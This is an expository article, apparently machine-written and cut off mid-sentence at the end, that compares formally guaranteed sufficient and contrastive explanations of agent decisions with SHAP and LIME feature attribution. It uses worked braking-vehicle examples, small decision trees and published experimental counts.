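# Explaining Agent Decisions: Guaranteed Sufficient Explanations Compared with Feature Attribution

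## What the two kinds of explanation say about a decision

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a robot that steers, a car that brakes, or a program that plays a game. Many agents learn how to choose through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive numerical rewards. This training produces a policy, a function from what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at the network's weights why it picked one action over another. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such choices.

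*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) broadly divides explanations into two kinds. Feature selection picks out a set of inputs that accounts for the decision, and its strict form comes with a proof that those inputs force the decision. Feature attribution gives every input a number for its influence. The best-known attribution tools, SHAP and LIME, offer no such proof.

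*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the basic terms in the standard way. A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment. It consists of features, such as a sensor reading, a coordinate or a switch, each with its own range of possible values. A deterministic policy $\pi$ gives one action $a = \pi(s)$ for each state $s$, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for every action. The definitions below need a deterministic policy. Researchers developed most of them for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, but they also apply to a policy with a finite list of actions, because such a policy is a classifier whose classes are actions. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) relies on this to explain networks that navigate.

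### Sets of features that force or change the action

Suppose a vehicle observes three true-or-false features: an obstacle is near, the speed is high, and an emergency signal is on. Its policy is to brake if the obstacle is near and the speed is high, or if the signal is on. All three features are true, so the vehicle brakes.

A set of features $E$ is a sufficient explanation of that action if holding the features in $E$ at their present values forces the action, whatever the other features are. Write $v$ for the present state, $a = \pi(v)$ for the action and $\mathbb{F}$ for the set of all possible states. The condition is then

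$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \pi(x) = a$$

The signal alone is a sufficient explanation for braking, because when it is on, the vehicle brakes in all four combinations of obstacle and speed. Obstacle and speed together are also sufficient, since the vehicle then brakes with or without a signal. Speed alone is not sufficient, because the vehicle drives on if there is neither an obstacle nor a signal.

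The set of all features is always sufficient but useless as an explanation, so the goal is to find small sets. A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient explanation has fewer features. Here {obstacle, speed} and {signal} are both minimal, but only {signal} is minimum. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a minimal sufficient explanation an abductive explanation, or AXp, and lists "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for it.

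A set of feature values that guarantees a decision can be much smaller than the policy's structure suggests, even when the policy is easy to read. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions. One branch tests five squares before reaching a decision, but the actual values of two of those squares are enough to guarantee it.

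A contrastive explanation answers a different question: what would have to change? It is a minimal set $C$ of features for which some new values, with everything outside $C$ left alone, produce a different action:

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x_i = v_i\Big) \;\wedge\; \pi(x) \neq a$$

Switching off the signal alone does not release the brake, because the obstacle and the speed remain. Switching off the signal together with either the obstacle or the speed does release it, so the contrastive explanations are {obstacle, signal} and {speed, signal}.

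The word "some" in that definition matters when a feature has more than two values. Marques-Silva uses a list of rules for recognising dolphins, in which an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 counts as a dolphin. The set {length} is a contrastive explanation because changing the length to 4 would change the decision to "no", even though changing it to 3 would leave the decision at "yes". So changing the features in a contrastive explanation can change the decision but is not guaranteed to. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva define a stronger explanation that also specifies the new values and which features must stay the same, so that the decision changes regardless of the values of the remaining features.

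All these sets apply to one state. Ignatiev and colleagues explain the same logical function as the braking rule at another input, which for the vehicle means an obstacle near, low speed and no signal. The vehicle does not brake. The only minimal sufficient explanation is now {speed, signal}, and the contrastive explanations are {speed} and {signal}. None of these sets includes the obstacle. A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient explanation of it, so the obstacle is irrelevant here, although it is relevant when all three features are on.

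Sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other because the minimal hitting sets of either collection are the members of the other. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if no element can be removed without losing that property. The braking has two minimal sufficient explanations, {obstacle, speed} and {signal}. A set that hits both must contain the signal and either obstacle or speed, so the contrastive explanations are {obstacle, signal} and {speed, signal}. The minimal hitting sets of these are {signal} and {obstacle, speed}, which are the original sufficient explanations.

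If a set $E$ of fixed features shares no feature with some contrastive explanation $C$, then every feature in $C$ is free and some values of those features change the action, so $E$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $E$ is not sufficient, the free features contain a minimal set that allows a change of action, and this set is a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with $E$. The sufficient sets are thus exactly the sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. By the same argument, the sets that allow a change of action when freed are exactly those that share at least one feature with every sufficient set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. It follows that a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some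 contrastive explanation, so a complete list of either type of explanation is enough to determine which features are relevant.

### Scores: SHAP and LIME

SHAP takes its scores from a rule in game theory. Some players produce a value together, and the rule divides the value among them. Let $F$ be the set of players and $v(S)$ the value that a group $S$ achieves on its own. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

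$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, the bracket is what player $i$ adds on arrival, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the group $S$ is already there.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others vary. Assuming that the features are independent makes this expectation easier to estimate. Suppose the vehicle's output is 1 for braking and 0 otherwise, and each feature is on half the time, independently of the others. Then $v(S)$ is the share of cases in which the vehicle brakes, given that the features in $S$ are on.

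| Features known to be on | Share of cases with braking |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| obstacle | 3/4 |
| speed | 3/4 |
| obstacle and speed | 1 |
| signal, with or without others | 1 |

The obstacle enters first with probability 1/3 and raises the share by 1/8. It enters second, after the speed, with probability 1/6 and raises the share by 1/4. The obstacle adds nothing if the signal has already entered. Its score is therefore 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12, and the speed gets the same score. The signal enters first with probability 1/3 and adds 3/8, enters second with probability 1/3 and adds 1/4, and adds nothing if it enters last. Its score is 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24. The three scores sum to 3/8, which is the actual output, 1, minus the average output, 5/8. The scores always sum to this difference.

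In this decision, the signal has the highest score, forms the only minimum sufficient explanation, and occurs in every contrastive explanation, so the scores and the sets agree. Ignatiev and colleagues also found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's output in their 2020 experiments. However, the definitions don't guarantee such agreement. In some small decision trees, SHAP gives a score of zero to the one feature that decides the outcome.

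The table shows how closely the two approaches are related. For a yes-or-no output, if every state has some chance of occurring, a set is sufficient exactly when its entry is 1. A sufficiency proof establishes only whether the entry reaches 1, while the Shapley formula averages all the increases as features are added. A compromise is to accept a set once its entry reaches some threshold below 1, which Marques-Silva calls a probabilistic explanation. At a threshold of 0.7, "the speed is high" would pass as an explanation of the braking, although the vehicle does not brake in a quarter of high-speed cases.

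Lundberg and Lee offer a theorem in support of SHAP. Among all explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution to the model rises or stays the same. The theorem is correct, but it proves less than arguments for SHAP might suggest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness holds for a given function $v$, and the theorem does not determine which $v$ to use.

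The choice affects the scores even in the braking example. If the speed is high nine times in ten and the rest stays as before, the scores become 7/60 for the obstacle, 1/60 for the speed and 17/120 for the signal. The speed's score falls by four fifths, while the policy, the state and every sufficient and contrastive explanation stay the same. This is not obviously a defect, because if the speed is nearly always high, an observer learns little from the fact that it is high about why the vehicle braked this time. But a SHAP score therefore describes the policy together with an assumed population of states, and two people who assume different populations can correctly compute different scores for the same decision.

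LIME reaches its numbers by another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The procedure first describes the input by features that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then generates several thousand variants by removing random subsets of the features that are present, and runs the complicated model $f$ on each variant $z$. Each variant receives a weight $w(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original input and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally, the procedure selects a handful of features and chooses the coefficients of a linear model $g$ to make the weighted squared error small:

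$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

For the vehicle, suppose each of the eight states enters the sample once, with equal weight. The best linear fit has coefficients of 1/4 for the obstacle, 1/4 for the speed and 3/4 for the signal, with no constant term. This ranking matches SHAP's, but the model's prediction for the actual state is 1/4 + 1/4 + 3/4 = 1.25, and the quantity being predicted cannot exceed 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this problem in LIME, which fits a linear model to a probability, and notes that the obvious repairs make the coefficients harder to interpret. The coefficients also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If each feature that is switched off halves a state's weight, they become 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9.

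LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that this kind of regression returns exactly the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, but LIME uses different weights, which its inventors chose by judgement. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge their method's main limit: where a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing the result to the user. This check is useful but covers only those variants.

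### Finding a sufficient explanation

Sampling cannot establish that a set $E$ is sufficient, because every state that agrees with the present one on $E$ must lead to the same action. The usual tool is a verifier, a program that takes a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, and either returns an input that meets both conditions or proves that none exists. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to search for a state that agrees with the present one on $E$ but leads to a different action. If none exists, $E$ is sufficient.

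A simple greedy algorithm then finds a minimal sufficient explanation:

1. Start with all features fixed at their present values.
2. Free one feature, and ask the verifier whether the action can now change.
3. If it cannot, leave that feature free for good. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it.
4. Go on until every feature has had one turn.

The algorithm needs to test each feature only once. If a set of features doesn't guarantee the action, none of its subsets do either, so a feature that the algorithm had to keep early on can't become unnecessary later. A policy with a hundred features therefore needs a hundred queries, although a single query about a large network can take a very long time.

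The result is minimal, but it depends on the order of removal. If we try to free the obstacle first, then the speed, then the signal, we can free the obstacle and the speed because the fixed signal still forces the braking. The signal must then stay fixed, so the answer is {signal}. If we try the signal first, we can free it because the obstacle and speed together still force the braking. We cannot then free either of those, so the answer is {obstacle, speed}, which is twice as long. Of the six possible orders, the four that do not begin with the signal end at {signal}.

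With hundreds of features, the order in which they are tried can greatly affect the explanation's length, so practical systems try the least influential features first. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022), which concerns naive Bayes classifiers (a simple statistical model), found in preliminary experiments that lexicographic order gave longer explanations. For neural networks, earlier work ranked features by how much the model's confidence changed when one feature was zeroed or inverted. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) gets a better order by computing bounds for the same small perturbations that the finished explanation has to withstand. Such a ranking is itself a crude feature attribution, so the two approaches can work together, with scores guiding the search and the verifier certifying the result.

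Finding an explanation that is guaranteed to be minimum takes more work, and the duality helps. Marques-Silva describes an algorithm that repeatedly proposes the smallest set containing at least one feature from every change of action found so far, then tests it. For the vehicle, it starts with the empty set, and the verifier might return the state with everything off, which means at least one of the three features must stay fixed. The algorithm then proposes the obstacle, but the verifier switches off speed and signal, and the vehicle no longer brakes. The same happens when it proposes the speed and the verifier switches off obstacle and signal. The signal is now the only single feature that appears in all three changes. It passes the test, and no smaller explanation exists.

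### What neither kind establishes

Sufficiency does not depend on whether the action is a good one. If "brake" were replaced by "accelerate" throughout the example, every sufficient explanation, contrastive explanation and SHAP score would stay the same. The proof shows that the policy must take the action under these conditions, but judging whether it should requires knowledge of driving.

The proof can still be very informative for such a person. Marques-Silva discusses a published decision tree for diagnosing a form of meningitis. One of its positive diagnoses has a sufficient explanation that includes no symptoms, only that the patient is over five years old and lives in a rural area. The explanation is logically correct, and it shows that no doctor should use the tree.

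Scores can expose a bad model in much the same way, without a proof. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

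Feature scores don't show which changes would keep the action and which would alter it. In the braking example, the signal has the highest score, but the vehicle still brakes with the signal off. A second policy brakes only if the signal is on and, in addition, the obstacle is near or the speed is high. With all three features on, and the same assumptions about how often each is on, the SHAP scores are 1/12 for the obstacle, 1/12 for the speed and 11/24 for the signal. The ranking and two of the three scores are the same as for the first policy, but switching off the signal alone now releases the brake. The contrastive explanations, which now include {signal} on its own, show this directly, while a reader who relies on the scores can easily get it wrong.

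### The domain of the guarantee

A sufficient explanation guarantees the same action whatever the other features are, so it needs a domain, the set of states the guarantee covers. The formula above uses all of $\mathbb{F}$, every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. For example, Marques-Silva describes a classifier that treats an animal's order and whether it has wings as separate features, and so allows elephants with wings. Adding a constraint excludes such cases, because the action then has to stay the same only in states that satisfy the constraint.

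If the vehicle only drives on a motorway, where its speed is always high, the obstacle alone is a sufficient explanation of the braking. This explanation is shorter because the domain already guarantees high speed, and it no longer holds once the vehicle drives on a slow street. Any set that is sufficient over one domain is sufficient over every part of it, so shrinking the domain can only make minimum explanations smaller or leave their size unchanged. The lengths of two explanations are therefore comparable only if their domains are the same. Some researchers infer the domain's constraints from training data, in which case the guarantee also depends on whether those constraints hold in use.

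With numerical features, a common domain is a small region around the current state. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) take a function of three real numbers that outputs 1 when $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \geq x_2 + x_3$, and explain its output at the point (1, 1, 1). Over all real numbers, the only sufficient explanation contains all three features, since a large enough change to any one of them changes the output. If the total change over all features may not exceed 1, the first feature is sufficient by itself, because with $x_1 = 1$ the other two can add up to at most 3, and the limit is 4. The duality with contrastive explanations still holds inside the region, but the proof does not cover a state just outside it.

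Some methods check an explanation only against versions of the input with parts deleted, a domain so narrow that the test rules out very little. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves that passing this test is a strictly weaker condition than sufficiency. Its example is a graph (a network of nodes and links) that a classifier has labelled free of cycles. Deleting nodes or links never creates a cycle, so a single node passes as an explanation. Similarly, the vehicle does not brake when an obstacle is near, its speed is low and there is no signal. Switching more features off will never make it brake, so a deletion test accepts even the empty set as an explanation. An explanation that holds over all states has to include both the low speed and the absent signal, because changing either one would make the vehicle brake.

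## Decision trees in which SHAP gives the deciding feature a score of zero

The SHAP scores and the sufficient explanations singled out the same feature for the braking vehicle, but Létoffé and colleagues work through two small decision trees in which the two methods don't single out the same one.

The first tree has three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are twelve possible inputs. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the other features are. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 4 for one input where feature 2 is 0, 7 for one input where feature 2 is 1, and 0 for the other four. The output is never 4 or 7 when feature 3 is 2.

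The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), with output 1. Fixing feature 1 forces that output, so {1} is a sufficient explanation, and the only minimal one. It is also the only contrastive explanation, so features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. Yet if all twelve inputs are equally likely, the exact SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1, 1/12 (about 0.083) for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3.

The zero comes from four contributions, one for each set of features that may already be fixed when feature 1 arrives:

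| Already fixed | Average output | Average after fixing feature 1 | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| feature 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| feature 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| features 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

SHAP gives feature 1 a score of zero because of the outputs 4 and 7, which occur only when feature 1 is 0 but raise the average from which SHAP starts. With nothing fixed, that average is above 1, so fixing feature 1 lowers it. Once feature 3 is fixed at 2, the outputs 4 and 7 are impossible and the average drops to 1/2, so fixing feature 1 raises it. These two effects cancel exactly. Feature 3 gets its large negative score because fixing it before feature 1 removes the 4 and the 7 from the average.

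The second tree is a regression tree, so it outputs a number rather than a class. It has two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. At the input (1, 1), feature 1 again determines the output by itself.

| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 5/4 |
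| both | 1 |

Feature 1 raises the average by 1/4 if it is added first and lowers it by 1/4 if it is added second. Each order has probability 1/2, so feature 1's score is 0. Feature 2 raises the average by 1/2 if it is added first and doesn't change it if it is added second, so its score is 0.25.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, generalize this tree to a family of trees by replacing −1/2 and 3/2 with $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any nonzero number. Feature 1 still scores 0, while feature 2, which is irrelevant, scores $\alpha$, so its score can be arbitrarily large. The paper also gives a tree with four features in which features 1 and 2 together decide the outcome but both score 0, while the two irrelevant features score −0.042 and −0.208. Létoffé and colleagues add models with real-valued inputs and outputs, including a continuous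 one, in which the deciding feature still scores 0.

### What can be said for SHAP

SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. A defender of SHAP can therefore argue that the scores explain this difference, and that what forces the output is a separate question. In the second tree, the difference is 1/4, and the scores 0 and 1/4 add up to it.

This defence holds mathematically. One of Shapley's axioms gives a score of zero to any player who never changes the value of any group. Feature 2 changes the average when feature 1 is not fixed, so the axiom permits its non-zero score. The axiom also permits a feature that has an effect to score zero, which happens here because the feature's effects cancel.

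The defence does not justify the usual reading of the scores, in which a score of 0 means that a feature contributes nothing. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace this reading to a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and it is false in both trees. The scores are odd even as an account of the difference from the average. Fixing feature 1 alone takes the average from 3/4 to exactly 1, while fixing feature 2 alone overshoots to 5/4, yet SHAP attributes the whole difference to feature 2.

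Another objection applies only to the first tree. It is a classifier, and if 0, 1, 4 and 7 are names of classes, their average has no meaning. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that treating classes as numbers is artificial. The natural remedy is to explain an output that is 1 when the tree chooses the actual class and 0 otherwise. The average of that output is 1/2 until feature 1 is fixed and 1 afterwards, so the paradox disappears, with feature 1 scoring 1/2 and the other two features scoring 0.

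The error disappears for every classifier whose output is 1 when it gives the actual answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose feature $i$ is sufficient by itself. Then $v(S \cup \{i\}) = 1$ for every set $S$, and since $v(S)$ can't exceed 1, feature $i$ never contributes a negative amount. Its contribution when added first is positive unless the classifier always gives the same answer, so apart from that case feature $i$ can't score zero. A similar comparison shows that no other feature can score higher. For an agent with a finite list of actions, numbering the actions (for example, 0 for left, 1 for right and 2 for brake) and running SHAP on the number risks the errors of the first tree. Running SHAP on whether the policy takes the actual action avoids giving a feature that is sufficient by itself a score of zero.

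The second tree escapes this objection because its outputs are real quantities, as a steering angle would be. But is it typical? An exact zero requires a precise balance. If the tree's outputs for feature 1 at 0 are $a$ and $b$ in place of −1/2 and 3/2, the scores are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{4 - a - 3b}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b - a}{8}$$

and feature 1 scores zero only if $a + 3b = 4$. A wrong ranking needs no such coincidence. With $a = 0$ and $b = 3/2$, the scores are −1/16 and 3/16, so the irrelevant feature still gets three times the weight of the deciding one. The zero depends on the assumed population too. If feature 2 is 1 nine times in ten, the original tree's scores become −0.2 for feature 1 and 0.05 for feature 2, and the deciding feature is back on top.

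### How often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

A few constructed trees can't show how common the problem is, so *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines all 65,536 functions of four true-or-false features with a true-or-false output. Each function has 16 inputs, giving 1,048,576 decisions to explain. For each decision, the paper computes the exact SHAP scores and determines which features are relevant.

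| Finding | Cases | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 781,696 | 65,320 (99.67%) |
| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 105,184 | 40,448 (61.72%) |
| a relevant feature scores zero | 43,008 | 7,800 (11.90%) |
| an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one scores zero | 5,728 | 2,592 (3.96%) |

The percentages overstate the risk for a single decision, because the last column counts a function even if only one of its sixteen inputs is bad. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of the decisions. In more than 1,500 decisions, every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one.

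Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with true-or-false features and explained the tree's output at every possible input.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Inputs where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 16 (25.0%) |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 38 (59.4%) |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 290 (56.6%) |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 288 (56.3%) |
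| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 32 (3.1%) |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 331 (32.3%) |

That is 995 of 3,200 inputs, or 31%. No relevant feature in these trees ever scored exactly zero, which supports the view that the most striking examples are unusual. Wrong rankings were common, but these trees may not be typical of those used in practice. Several of the datasets tabulate artificial logical functions, such as a parity check and a multiplexer.

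These rankings also use the absolute size of the scores and ignore their signs, which can carry useful information. In the braking example, when an obstacle is near, the speed is low and there is no signal, the vehicle does not brake, and the obstacle is irrelevant. With each feature on half the time, the SHAP scores for braking are +1/12 for the obstacle, −7/24 for the speed and −5/12 for the signal. The obstacle's score counts as an error in the first row of the count above, but its positive sign correctly shows that a near obstacle makes braking more likely. An overseer might well want to know this, and that the vehicle drove on anyway. The minimal sufficient explanation leaves the obstacle out because, under this policy, a near obstacle can cause braking but never prevent it, so holding it fixed does not help to guarantee that the vehicle drives on.

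Many of the published examples have this form. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of four features that outputs 1 when the fourth is on and exactly one of the other three is off. With all four on, the output is 0. The fourth feature is irrelevant but has the largest score, 0.17, while the three relevant features score −0.12 each. The signs of these scores fairly describe the three relevant features as pushing toward the actual output of 0 and the fourth as pushing away from it. Similarly, in one input from the xd6 dataset, the only two features that are on are irrelevant but rank above six relevant ones.

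The signs of the scores don't always help, however. Suppose a policy with five features acts if the first four are all on, or if the fifth is on and at least two of the first four are off. When all five are on, the policy acts, and the only minimal sufficient explanation is the first four features together. The fifth is irrelevant, because if exactly one of the first four goes off, the policy stops acting whether the fifth is on or not. If each feature is on half the time, the fifth still scores 23/160, about 0.144, while each of the others scores 9/80, about 0.113. All five scores are positive, so a reader who considers the signs would still name the wrong feature as the main reason for the action.

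A relevant feature can also score zero when the output can only be true or false. *A Refutation* includes a function in which one feature selects which of two others determines the output. In a vehicle, that feature could be a switch between two obstacle sensors, with the policy braking if the selected sensor detects an obstacle. When both sensors detect one, the selected sensor scores 3/8, the other 1/8 and the switch 0. The switch is relevant because its position and the selected sensor's reading together force the braking. It scores zero because SHAP averages over all orders in which the features can be added, and the switch raises the chance of braking as much as it lowers it. An engineer who ignored the switch would miss something the vehicle's safety depends on.

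The construction works at any scale. It takes any function, copies it onto a separate set of features, and adds a switch between the two copies. When the inputs to both copies match, the switch's contributions cancel by symmetry. Huang and Marques-Silva use this to prove that for every odd number of features $n \geq 3$, at least $2^{2^{(n-1)/2}} - 2$ functions have a relevant feature that scores zero. They prove similar results for the other findings in the count. These bounds show that such cases exist at every size, but not that they are common. For nine features, the bound is 65,534 functions out of $2^{512}$. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose and leave the true distribution to later research.

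The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation* in 2023. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which makes the same argument with a single decision tree. In that tree, changing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 changes the output, and feature 1 appears in no minimal explanation of either kind.

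Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and the 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP reassessed. A method can help scientists find patterns over thousands of predictions even if it misranks the features in a tenth or a third of them. But for someone who has to judge one action of one agent, the only explanation that matters may be one of those with misranked features.

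### Errors in the estimates

Everything so far concerns exact SHAP scores. The SHAP software usually estimates them, because the exact formula involves every subset of the features, and this estimation can be a separate source of error.

Huang and Marques-Silva measured this on the same six datasets. They converted the trees into a type of logical circuit for which exact scores are quick to compute. They gave the SHAP software a uniform sample of each tree's inputs and outputs so both calculations assumed the same population. The software never reproduced the exact scores. It ranked the features correctly for 113 of the 3,200 inputs (3.5%), all in two of the datasets. It had more than four pairs of features in the wrong order for 71% of the inputs and more than eight for 30% (a ranking of ten features contains 45 pairs).

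A better estimator would reduce these errors by bringing the estimates closer to the exact scores, but it would not fix the problems with the exact scores themselves, including the zero for feature 1 in the two trees.

Programs that compute guaranteed explanations can also have bugs. A proof of sufficiency applies to the definition of an explanation, so a user also has to trust the code that computes it. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, publishes files for its tool PyXAI that correspond to examples in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2025). The files concern a tie-breaking rule and contrastive explanations of two kinds of tree ensemble.

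### Do LIME and Anchor find sufficient sets?

Users can also mistake a heuristic explanation for a sufficient one. Instead of scores, Anchor returns a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model will most likely give this output." The rule looks much like a sufficient explanation, but Anchor finds it by sampling, so it isn't guaranteed to be sufficient.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested heuristic explanations on boosted trees. A boosted-tree model consists of many small decision trees, each of which adds a number to the total for one class. The model predicts the class with the highest total. They translated the whole model into logical constraints and used a solver to search for an input that matched the explanation but received a different class. If the solver found one, they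 called the explanation optimistic. If the explanation was sufficient but included unnecessary features, they called it pessimistic. Their tool, XPlainer, adds features to optimistic explanations and removes them from pessimistic ones.

In one example, a model for classifying animals correctly labels a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, teeth or fins and gives no milk. A toad in the same dataset also fits this description, but the model labels it as an amphibian. A sufficient explanation needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

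On two of the five datasets, Anchor's explanations were optimistic for more than 99% of the inputs, and on two others for more than 80%. LIME's explanations were more often pessimistic, and neither tool consistently produced fewer optimistic ones. XPlainer took about as long as LIME and Anchor, so the guarantee added little time on models of this size. Marques-Silva (2023) concludes more generally in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that the feature sets from tools of this kind are insufficient in the vast majority of cases.

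The 99% rate comes from a strict test. A single counterexample anywhere in the input space makes an explanation optimistic, even if the rule holds for all other inputs. Anchor's rules are meant to hold only for most inputs, and LIME isn't meant to produce rules. A fairer test of Anchor would measure how often its rules fail.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues addressed that question in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. Anchor reports an estimated precision with each explanation. Precision is the share of matching inputs that receive the predicted output, which in the vehicle's table is the share of cases with braking. The researchers trained small neural networks with about 25 neurons per layer, on data about incomes, loans and reoffending by released prisoners. They restricted all weights and activations to −1 or 1 so that logical formulas could describe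 the networks exactly. The formula for each network had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses.

They then used a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a formula, to count the inputs that matched the rule and how many of those also received the predicted output. The second number divided by the first is the rule's true precision. Exact counting was too slow even for these networks, so they used an approximate counter with a known error bound. They counted over all possible inputs and also, because Anchor is designed to explain a model locally, over only the inputs close to the original one. Anchor's explanations were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. The precision that Anchor reports for a rule is therefore not a safe substitute for checking the model.

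### Shapley values computed from sufficiency

Marques-Silva and colleagues don't want to give up Shapley values. They blame the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, the expected output, and propose another:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Shapley formula is unchanged. When features are added one at a time in random order, exactly one of them turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, and a feature's score is the probability that it is the one that does so. Shapley and Shubik measured voters' power the same way in 1954, with winning coalitions in place of sufficient sets.

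In both trees at the start, feature 1 now scores 1 and every other feature scores 0. When the vehicle brakes with every feature on, the signal scores 2/3, and the obstacle and the speed each score 1/6. When it drives on past the near obstacle, the speed and the absent signal each score 1/2, and the obstacle scores 0. In the policy with five features, the first four each score 1/4 and the fifth scores 0.

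In every case, a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Renaming or renumbering the classes doesn't change the scores, and neither does changing how common each state is, as long as the set of possible states stays the same.

The new scores lose some information in exchange. They can't be negative, so the obstacle, which counted toward braking, now looks the same as a feature the policy never uses. They also don't distinguish a feature that is sufficient by itself from one that is necessary. The second policy in the earlier example brakes only if the signal is on and either the obstacle is near or the speed is high. When all three conditions hold, its new scores are 2/3 for the signal and 1/6 for each of the other features, the same as for the first policy. However, switching off the signal releases the brake under the second policy and not under the first. SHAP,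 by contrast, gave the signal different scores under the two policies.

The new scores can also be harder to compute. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that such a repair was unlikely to be efficient. For the circuits in their experiments, exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so this cannot be done in polynomial time for these circuits unless P = NP.

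The later papers therefore estimate the scores. Their tool, nuSHAP, uses an algorithm that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009. It draws random orders of the features, finds which feature completes a sufficient set in each order, and returns the share of orders in which each feature did so. The user chooses an acceptable error and the probability of exceeding it, and these determine how many orders to draw. The experiments allowed a 1.5% probability of an error above 0.0015. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its estimate is always exactly 0.

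Every order requires several tests of sufficiency. For decision trees and some other simple models, each test is fast. For large models a verifier would be far too slow to run so many times, so nuSHAP replaces the set of all possible inputs by a sample, such as the training data. The test then takes three steps:

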